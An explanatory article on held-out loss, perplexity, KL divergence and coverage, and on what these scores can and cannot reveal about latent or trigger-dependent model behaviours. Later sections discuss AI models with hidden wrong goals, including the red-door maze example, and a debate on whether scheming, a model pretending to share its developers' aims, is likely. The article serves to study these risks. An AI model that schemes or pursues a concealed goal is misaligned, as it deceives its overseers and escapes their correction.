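# What held-out prediction scores reveal about hidden model behaviours

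## How prediction is scored in self-supervised pre-training

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on unlabelled raw data, such as web pages or photographs. The training program hides part of each example, the model predicts the hidden part from the rest, and the program compares the prediction with the original. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, all begin this way. Developers call this first stage pre-training and the resulting model a base model. Post-training then uses examples or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant or an agent.

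Researchers usually measure progress during pre-training by how well the model predicts data outside its training set. The score is a single number that summarises a very large number of small predictions about ordinary text or images. It is much less clear what this score can show about undesired behaviour that a model has learned but does not ordinarily display, and this depends on how the score is calculated.

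### Where the answers come from

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the start of a text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* uses the example "So long and thanks for all". After "So long and thanks for", the correct next token is "all", which is already in the text, so nobody has to label it.

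At each position, the model receives the true preceding text regardless of what it predicted earlier, a method called teacher forcing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in ordinary use a model has to continue from its own output instead. The training score therefore measures only how well the model predicts text that people wrote.

A model can also be trained to predict tokens hidden anywhere in a text, not just the next one. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a language model from Google, to recover a random 15% of the tokens in each text from the words on both sides. For example, if two words are blanked out of "the early bird catches the worm", the model has to fill in both. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses that sentence, treats next-token prediction as a special case of masking in which the mask covers everything to the right.

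The same idea works for images. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cut each image into square patches, hid 75% of them and trained a model to fill in the missing pixels. The share had to be higher than the 15% used for text because neighbouring patches look alike. If only a few patches are hidden, a model can fill them in by extending the surrounding lines and textures, and learn little about objects or scenes.

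### Cross-entropy and perplexity

For a single token, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. A probability of 1 gives a score of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Wrong tokens matter only because any probability they receive is no longer available for the right one. The average over a text of $n$ tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

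$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the true token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $q$ is the model's probability. *OPUS* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, defines a language model's loss the same way. If the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose a model has read "So" and must predict the next four tokens. The probabilities below are invented for the sake of the arithmetic.

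| True token | Probability from the model | Minus natural log |
|---|---|---|
| long | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| and | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| thanks | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| for | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 4.828, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.207 nats per token. Nearly half the total comes from "long".

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, $\exp(L)$, which here is $\exp(1.207) \approx 3.34$. Equivalently, the four probabilities multiply to 0.008, the inverse of that is 125, and the fourth root of 125 is 3.34. A hypothetical model that split its probability evenly among 3.34 tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. Lower perplexity is better. A second model that gave "long" a probability of 0.20 and matched the first model everywhere else would have a loss of 1.034 and a perplexity of 2.81.

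Perplexity is older than neural language models. *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, reports it for three simple models built from word counts in 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On a separate test set of 1.5 million words from the same newspaper, the model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Using the preceding word as well lowered this to 170, and using the preceding two words lowered it to 109.

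### Scores for reconstruction

For masked tokens the formula hardly changes. The sum runs over the set $M$ of masked positions, and the model sees the damaged text $\tilde{x}$ in place of the preceding words:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\log q(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Pixels are numbers, so the natural measure for images is distance. For a patch with $P \times P$ pixels and $C$ colour channels, *Bootstrapped Masked Autoencoders for Vision BERT Pretraining* (2022) divides the squared distance between the predicted patch $\hat{x}_k$ and the true patch $x_k$ by the number of values in the patch. Averaging over the masked patches gives the mean squared error:

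$$L_{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k \in M}\frac{1}{P^2 C}\,\lVert \hat{x}_k - x_k \rVert^2$$

If a patch held just two values, 0.2 and 0.6, and the model guessed 0.3 and 0.4, the squared errors would be 0.01 and 0.04, and their mean would be 0.025. The score excludes visible patches. He and colleagues describe this choice as purely practical, since scoring every pixel lowered accuracy on later tasks by about half a percentage point. *A Mixture of Experts Foundation Model for Scanning Electron Microscopy Image Analysis* (2026) instead uses the absolute error, because microscope images contain outliers that squaring would magnify.

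A patch score is computed from a single guess rather than a probability distribution, so it can't be converted to perplexity. Researchers often rescale squared error into the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the mean.

### Why a loss needs a comparison

Is 1.207 nats a good score? Nobody can tell from the number alone. Write $p$ for the true probabilities with which the data arise and $q$ for the model's. Since $\log q = \log p - \log(p/q)$, the expected loss splits exactly in two:

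$$\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log q]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p]}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero for language because several words can sensibly follow most beginnings. The KL divergence is the extra loss from the model's probabilities differing from those of the data. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

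*N-gram Language Models* illustrates the split with a horse race. Bettors back eight horses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four. The entropy of the bets is 2 bits, so the best possible code needs an average of 2 bits per bet to tell a bookmaker which horse to back. A code that treats all eight horses as equally likely needs 3 bits. The 1-bit difference is the KL divergence, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) likewise explains as the extra bits from using a code built for the wrong distribution.

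This is simple arithmetic for horses with known odds, but no one knows the odds for web text. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that pre-training has access only to samples from the data, not to their probabilities. A page shows which word its author chose, but not how likely the alternatives were. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that we therefore can't tell how much of the loss on a single word is unavoidable and how much is due to the model, unless we ask humans. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about whole distributions. In general, nobody can estimate the KL divergence from samples, nor the related coverage profile (the share of responses from the data to which the model gives at least N times less probability than the data does). But anyone can compute the cross-entropy,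 which is an upper bound on the KL divergence.

The model's own uncertainty does not give the entropy of the data either. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* predicts that, once training has converged, the average entropy of a model's predictions equals its cross-entropy loss on the training data, and its measurements on the open OLMo 2 models agree. Since that loss includes the KL divergence, the model's uncertainty does too. Larger models have both a lower loss and a lower entropy on the same text.

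Comparison gets around the problem. If models A and B face the same data, the unknown entropy is the same for both and cancels:

$$L_A - L_B = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_A) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_B)$$

A gap of 0.1 nats in loss between two models means, up to sampling error, that the model with the lower loss is 0.1 nats closer to the data on average. But a model that splits text into smaller pieces makes more predictions, most of them easier, and this alone can make its loss per token look better. *Large Language Models* therefore advises comparing perplexities only between models with the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Another remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which gives a score in bits per byte.

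### What "held out" means

A model could reach a low loss by memorising its training text, so developers divide their data before training. They train the model on one part and compute the loss on another, the held-out part. If test text gets into the training set, which is called data contamination, the model assigns that text too high a probability. Even without contamination, developers who check the same test set after every change will gradually tune the model to that set, so careful developers use a separate development set for daily work and save the test set for the end.

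The held-out data normally comes from the same source as the training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses the ideal kind of validation set, one that is independent of the training data and identically distributed. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) comes close to this by taking its validation text from a different shard, or slice, of the same filtered web collection. The two slices have no web addresses in common, but they share 45 identical texts, mostly boilerplate pages, which make up about 0.8% of the validation documents.

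Held-out examples are new to the model, but they are usually the same kinds of example it was trained on. A held-out sample of web pages contains roughly the same mixture of recipes, forum threads and patent filings as the training pages, so material that is rare in training is also rare in the held-out sample. To measure how well a model predicts other kinds of text, an evaluator has to choose that text deliberately, and the score can change a great deal. For example, statistics from the *Wall Street Journal* are nearly useless for predicting Shakespeare.

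### Why developers rely on the score

Held-out loss takes little compute to measure. The model processes a fixed text once, and the loss is calculated from the probabilities it assigns to each token. The model writes no answers, so nobody has to grade any. Nobody has to label the text either, because the actual next token serves as the correct answer, as it does in training. Any sufficiently large body of text can therefore be used.

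The loss also changes smoothly as a model improves. Suppose the probability of the right answer to a hard question rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while some wrong answer remains more likely. The loss on the right answer falls from 6.9 to 4.6 nats, but accuracy on that question stays at zero. This advantage is easy to see with small models. *Crown, Frame, Reverse* (2025), a comparison of model designs, found no sign of learning on any benchmark in early experiments with 4 billion training tokens, so it ranked the designs by perplexity. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) follows similar reasoning for mathematics and programming tests on which small and medium models score near chance. It measures how much probability the models give to the correct answer, in bits per byte, rather than whether they produce it.

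### Latent behaviour and elicitation

A latent behaviour is a behaviour or ability that a model has learned but shows only under some prompts or after slight further training. Elicitation is bringing out such a behaviour by prompting, sampling many answers or light training.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a simple example. The question "What is 2 + 2?" has several defensible answers, including "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If a base model answers "A simple addition problem", an observer who sees only that reply can't tell whether the model can add. Suppose the same model replies "4" when the prompt begins with a solved question, "What is 3 + 5?" with the answer "8". One example is too little to teach arithmetic, but it can show the model which kind of answer is wanted. Donoway and colleagues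 observe that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical to anyone who compares only what models display.

Undesired behaviour can be latent in the same sense. A model may have learned to insult people, or to write code with a security hole, and do neither in ordinary use. Held-out loss depends on the probabilities that a particular model gives to the true tokens in a particular set of contexts, so a latent behaviour may have little or no effect on it in three situations. First, the behaviour may occur only in rare contexts, which supply few of the terms in the average. Second, it may depend on a trigger, a feature of the input that switches on a behaviour otherwise absent, and the held-out text may not include that trigger. Third, it may appear only after later training, when the score still describes an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one moment.

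## What a low held-out loss guarantees about behaviour

A low held-out loss limits what a model can do. The limits come from the KL divergence, the part of the loss due to the model's own errors. A small divergence guarantees that the model rarely produces behaviour absent from the data and leaves out little of what the data contain.

Here $x$ is a context, such as a question, and $y$ is a complete response to it. The response has probability $p(y \mid x)$ in the data and $q(y \mid x)$ under the model. The divergence is per response, not per token, and is averaged over contexts from the same source as the held-out data.

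### Adding behaviour that the data lack

Suppose that only polite replies ever follow a certain question in the data, but the model replies with an insult with probability $m$. That leaves $1-m$ for the polite replies. Even if the model shares this out in exactly the right proportions, every polite reply gets $1-m$ times its true probability, which raises the loss by $-\ln(1-m)$. Any error in the proportions raises it further. If $q'$ is the model's distribution over polite replies alone, rescaled to add up to 1, then

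$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q') - \ln(1-m) \;\ge\; -\ln(1-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}.$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats per response therefore means that at most 1.98% of responses are insults. The divergence alone can't give a tighter limit, because a model that is perfect apart from its insults can reach exactly 1.98%.

Pinsker's inequality is better known but gives a looser limit. It guarantees that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the data give to any one event.

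| KL divergence per response (nats) | Limit on a behaviour absent from the data | Limit from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 100% |

Pinsker's inequality is looser because it has to hold for every event, including events that happen about half the time. If half the replies in the data contain a joke, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows the model to joke in up to about 60% of its replies. The same divergence allows a much smaller increase for a behaviour that never occurs in the data, and one that occurs in 1% of replies can rise to about 4.4%.

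A limit of 2% still allows 20,000 insults in a million answers. The limit also applies only to the average, so a model could stay within 0.02 nats and still insult people four times out of five in a context that makes up 1% of the data.

The divergence on real text is unknown, so these limits describe what a good predictor must be like but can't certify any particular model. Using the cross-entropy instead gives a useless limit. At 1.2 nats per token, a 200-token reply has a cross-entropy of 240 nats, which gives a limit of $1 - e^{-240}$, or effectively 100%. Comparing models doesn't help either, because it only gives a minimum for the divergence. If another model's loss is 0.1 nats lower per response, the first model's divergence is at least 0.1 nats and may be far more.

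### Leaving out what the data contain

A model can also give too little probability to responses that do occur in the data. The coverage profile of Chen and colleagues measures how much of the data a model neglects by a given factor $N$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p \,\|\, q) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

For example, take $N = 1000$ and a response that the data give with probability 1 in 100. It counts as neglected if the model gives it 1 in 100,000 or less. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, whereas the coverage profile shows how often the ratio is very large. Chen and colleagues prove that the average limits the extremes. For any $N$ above $e$ (about 2.718),

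$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(p \,\|\, q) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

The proof is short. Write $r$ for the ratio $p/q$. The logarithm of $r$ is negative wherever the model gives a response too much probability, and these negative terms could hide large positive ones. Adding $1/r - 1$ removes the problem, because $\ln r - 1 + 1/r$ is never negative. The addition can't raise the average, since the average of $1/r$ over the data is just the total probability that the model gives to responses found there, which is at most 1. So

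$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_p[\ln r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\ln r - 1 + \tfrac{1}{r}\right] \;\ge\; \mathrm{Cov}_N \cdot \left(\ln N - 1 + \tfrac{1}{N}\right).$$

The last step drops every response with a ratio below $N$. Each remaining response contributes at least $\ln N - 1 + 1/N$, because $\ln r - 1 + 1/r$ increases with $r$ for $r > 1$. Dividing by this minimum and ignoring the small $1/N$ term gives the bound.

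With a divergence of 2 nats and $N = 1000$, the bound is $2/5.91$, or about 34%. The model could therefore assign a thousand times too little probability to up to about a third of the data's responses. Raising $N$ to a million only lowers the bound to 16%.

The bound is weak, but it can't be tightened much. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-outcome example in which one outcome has a probability of 30% in the data and 0.03% in the model. The divergence is 1.82 nats, and the bound at $N = 1000$ is 31%, while the true value is 30%.

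### Why coverage matters for sampling

Coverage matters because people often take many samples from a model and keep the best, a method called best-of-N sampling. An answer with probability 1 in 1,000 takes about 1,000 samples to find, and one with probability 1 in a million takes about a million. The same is true of a hidden behaviour that an evaluator tries to elicit by repeated sampling.

Chen and colleagues prove the connection in both directions. If $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most one half, $2N\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples are enough for the best one to come within $\mathrm{Cov}_N + \varepsilon$ of the success rate of responses taken from the data. For $N = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 9,200 samples. If $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 34%, as in the example above, the best sample's success rate could still be up to 35 percentage points below that of responses taken from the data.

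Conversely, any model with poor coverage will do badly on some tasks. Suppose the only correct responses to a task are those to which the model assigns at most $1/(2N)$ of their probability in the data. In $N$ attempts, the model's chance of producing a correct response is at most half the total probability of those responses in the data.

Training by reward depends on coverage too. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts at it fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a batch of 16 contains a successful answer only 1.6% of the time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) calls favourable coverage in the base model a central premise of post-training. It adds that the attempts come from the model as it changes, so training depends on the current checkpoint's coverage, and the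 base model's coverage may not last.

### Long responses weaken the guarantee

The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, so a gap of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. At 5 nats, a behaviour absent from the data could appear in 99% of responses, and the coverage bound at $N = 1000$ is 85%. At 1,000 tokens, the coverage bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

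The bound also implies that the required number of samples grows exponentially, roughly as $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in success. For a shortfall of 0.1 and a divergence of 2 nats, the required number is about 485 million. For a response twice as long, with twice the divergence, it is about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

Real coverage can be much better than this. Chen and colleagues trained small language models to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. At the end of training, the divergence was proportional to the number of layers, but the coverage profile was about the same at all three lengths. The models quickly learned the 94% of graphs that had only one valid path. Another 5% required a rule that the models could not learn from their examples. The longer graphs in this group had more forks, and each fork added to the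 loss, but a neglected response counts only once towards the coverage profile, however badly the model misses it.

In an even simpler case, an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a model learns from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the outcome, in which case a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The divergence is then infinite, although the model has missed only 0.1% of the data. A high divergence therefore does not prove that coverage is poor, although a low one guarantees that it is good.

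### When the loss improves and coverage gets worse

The bound is only an upper limit, so coverage can get worse within it while the loss falls. This happened in another of the graph experiments by Chen and colleagues. Each graph had four valid paths from start to target, and the data used one of them. A rule about odd and even numbers picked the path in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule picked it in the other 10%. A model could in principle work out from the prompt which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard to learn during the fine-tuning the experiment tracked.

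The divergence fell throughout training. Coverage improved until about halfway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph equally well, then worsened as the model came to favour the common rule. For large numbers of samples, the coverage profile predicted success better than the divergence did.

In an idealised case, a model has narrowed the choice to two paths, one for each rule, but can't determine which rule applies.

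| | Splits its probability 50/50 | Splits it 90/10 in favour of the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.693 nats | 0.325 nats |
| Correct on the first attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Correct at least once in five attempts | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Coverage profile at N = 5 | 0% | 10% |

Moving to the 90/10 split halves the divergence and makes the first attempt much more likely to succeed. But the correct path for the rarer graphs now gets only a tenth of the probability it should, so the model is less likely than before to succeed within five attempts.

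Malladi and colleagues found the same conflict in a task with eight valid paths per graph. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the lowest cross-entropy and the most correct first attempts, but three methods that stop training on examples the model already fits did much better when the model had eight attempts. One of these methods, TailSFT, also worked on OLMo-3 7B, an open language model. It raised the share of MBPP+ programming problems that the model solved within 16 attempts from 74.7% to 78.8%, but lowered the share solved at the first attempt from 53.0% to 51.4%.

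To avoid picking a checkpoint with poor coverage, Chen and colleagues propose using held-out data to run a tournament between checkpoints. The developer compares each checkpoint with every other one, counting the held-out responses to which the other gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The checkpoint whose highest count is lowest wins. In the graph experiment, the tournament chose checkpoints that did better over many attempts than the one with the lowest divergence. The method uses only the probabilities that the models assign, so developers don't need to know the true probabilities of the data.

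### Adding is cheap and omitting is expensive

Because the loss is logarithmic, leaving out a behaviour that occurs in the data can raise it much more than adding one that doesn't. If a model shows a behaviour 1% of the time that never occurs in the data, its loss rises by 0.010 nats. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of the data and the model shows it only once in a million responses, the loss rises by 0.082 nats, eight times as much. If the model gives that behaviour zero probability, the loss is infinite.

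Training on this loss therefore produces models that give some probability to almost everything in their data. The loss penalises them much less for a small amount of extra behaviour that the data doesn't contain.

That matters because real text contains plenty of undesired behaviour, including deceit and abuse. Suppose 5% of the letters in a collection of investment offers are fraudulent. A perfect predictor that continues "Dear investor" would write a fraudulent letter 5% of the time. A model with a divergence of 0.02 nats in this context must do so between 1.8% and 10.6% of the time. If the letter is plainly fraudulent by its second paragraph, a good predictor has to continue the fraud.

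A low held-out loss is evidence that the base model can produce behaviour that is common in the data. For example, a model that never predicted abuse would score worse on a held-out sample of web pages than one that predicted it accurately. The loss does not show which parts of the text people would want a model to imitate.

### Contexts that the held-out data lack

All these guarantees are averages over contexts like those in the held-out data. They cover text that the model generates itself from such a context, because the divergence is measured over the whole response. But they weaken quickly if users supply a different mixture of contexts. If some contexts are up to 100 times more common in use than in the held-out data, the average divergence in use could be up to 100 times higher. A divergence of 0.02 nats could become 2 nats, and the upper limit on how often the model shows a behaviour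 absent from the data would rise from 2% to 86%. Chen and colleagues assume the same mixture of prompts before and after post-training, and note that their results need an extra factor if the mixtures differ.

A low held-out loss places no limit on what a model does in contexts that never occur in the data. The data define no correct continuation for such contexts, so the model's behaviour there adds nothing to the divergence. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a model on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it beginnings such as "abaa", which can't occur in the data because an a follows a b. The model still made the numbers of a's and b's match in 43.7% of cases, although the loss didn't require this. Two other models, which had extra training on helpful or misleading examples, reached the same test loss but matched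 the numbers at very different rates.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for contexts that are possible but very unlikely. They start from an artificial data distribution that supports in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For any divergence above zero and a sufficiently long prompt, they construct a model that is within that divergence of the data distribution but gets the task wrong.

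### Different goals with the same score

The same gap exists for models that pursue goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically there. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Held-out mazes from the same source would not distinguish the two agents, since the doors would also be red. The example uses rewards, but the argument applies equally to a prediction loss.

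More informative training data would not always help, because training selects a model only by its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward arrives with the light, so a careful observer could tell from the data that the reward depends on the light. But an agent whose goal is to press buttons and one whose goal is to produce light would both press the button as often as they can, so they would score equally.

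So far this is hard to dispute, but the conclusion that the wrong goal is likely is controversial. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when the data can't distinguish between many goals, there are many more ways to have a wrong goal than the right one, so most goal-directed models that score well will have a wrong one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this kind of counting. They mainly target a related argument by Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims in order to pursue its own. They reply that the same reasoning would "prove" that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples get most of the others wrong, yet networks trained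 on this problem generalise. Other researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training set and no better than chance on new examples, which showed that bad solutions exist close to the good ones, even though ordinary training doesn't reach them.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a separate inner goal that could be wrong. They see goals as a way of describing behaviour, and think models mostly imitate the patterns of behaviour in their training data. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

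The comparison with addition shows that counting possible solutions is a poor way to predict which one training finds, but it is less conclusive about goals. A network that has only memorised its 992 sums fails on held-out sums, so the held-out score shows that it memorised them, whereas an agent that seeks red things passes every held-out maze. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that good performance often carries over to test sets that look fairly different from the training set, but this does not show that it carries over to every context where two goals conflict.

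Defenders of the counting argument replied that it should give more weight to simpler solutions. This version correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it still leaves many simple goals other than the intended one. Nobody knows exactly how training weights the possible solutions, and the conclusion depends heavily on that weighting. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to a puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. The essay still gives counting arguments some weight as evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train models.

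Experiments can at least show which goal a particular training process produces. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points to an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent pursue it.

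## How far pre-training loss predicts abilities

A small KL divergence guarantees little about long responses, but in practice a model's loss predicts its abilities much better than this weak guarantee implies. Researchers found this by training many models and comparing their losses with their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers.

### One curve for models of many sizes

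Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and design. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The 12 test datasets, six in each language, included trivia, reading comprehension, professional exams and mathematical word problems.

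Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and Du and colleagues tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. For each dataset, they plotted score against loss on the training text, which differs little from held-out loss if text is rarely repeated during training. The points for all three models fell on one curve, so a large model early in training scored about the same as a small model late in training if their losses were the same. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss came with a rise in score. Another 28 models, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, largely fell on the same curves.

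Models with the same average loss usually have similar losses on exam answers, but mathematically they don't have to. A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on its loss on that answer, which could be very different even when the average is the same. The regularity is empirical, and Du and colleagues established it mainly for models that shared their training data, tokenizer and design.

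### Loss thresholds

Results on four datasets differed from the rest: MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and below that their scores rose. MMLU offers four options per question, so models with losses of 2.5 and 2.3 would both score about 25%.

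The figure of 2.2 applies only to that training text and tokenizer. But any threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the amount of data is fixed, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters roughly follows

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. The loss falls below a threshold $\eta$ once $N$ exceeds $N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1/3$, an ability whose threshold lies half as far above $L_\infty$ needs a model eight times as large.

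This would explain emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not, so nobody can foresee them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergence* (2025), a survey across several sciences, counts 137 examples in the 2022 paper's appendix. So even if every checkpoint so far has performed at chance, an evaluator can't assume that the next one will.

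### How well the forecasts hold up

Later studies mostly support the forecasts for averages over several benchmarks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, at several model sizes, and found that average accuracy on five benchmarks fell on a single curve when plotted against held-out loss. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, all seven models with a lower loss than the baseline also beat its average accuracy of 41.0%. Individual benchmarks were too noisy to rank the seven, and five of the ten benchmarks first tried showed no useful differences. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably between checkpoints, especially in small models.

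Forecasts for single tasks are much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, showed no trend, fluctuated, or got worse as the loss improved. This standard is demanding, since a task with a clear loss threshold would count as a failure. Some of the irregularity also came from the experiments. For example, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

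The choice of held-out text can also change which models do better at a given loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the held-out text came from C4, but the C4 models did better when it was computer code.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data determine how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another or on a test task. Model size, tokenizer and even large differences in design had little effect on this relationship. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same perplexity.

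Loss may not even be the best basis for a forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from the amount of computation $C$ used in training:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula was used to forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than any used in the fit. Its average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and its largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. Krajewski and colleagues argue that forecasting the loss first, and then accuracy from it, combines the errors of two fits. Their own fits used only models that scored at least five points above chance, so their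 method can forecast how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when a hidden one will appear.

### Smooth loss and sudden success

Simple arithmetic explains how loss can fall smoothly while the success rate on a task rises suddenly. Suppose a task has $k$ steps, and a model gets each step right with probability $p$ if the earlier steps were right. It completes the task with probability $p^k$. The loss per step is $\ell = -\ln p$, so the probability of success is $e^{-k\ell}$.

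| Probability of getting a step right | Loss per step (nats) | Success over 5 steps | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 82% |

Most of the fall in loss comes before the success rate on the 20-step task reaches 1%. As $p$ then rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the loss per step falls by less than 0.1 nats and the success rate rises from 12% to 82%. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At $p = 0.70$, a model that attempts 100 different 20-step tasks has a 92% chance of failing all of them and so scoring the same as a model with no ability.

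*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, across 19 models, scores on a test of multi-step reasoning stayed near zero up to about $2 \times 10^{25}$ training operations and then rose sharply. Yet the last step in one group of problems was simple division, which is not considered an emergent ability. The paper suggests that errors accumulating across the steps had kept the scores low.

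Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergent abilities in general might be a "mirage" created by the researcher's choice of metric. An all-or-nothing metric, such as requiring every digit of a sum to be correct, makes steady progress look like a jump. In a summary quoted in *Emergence*, they add that the jumps disappear "with different metrics or with better statistics". *Agentic Large Language Models* reproduces a comparison in which accuracy jumps while the loss on the same outputs declines smoothly.

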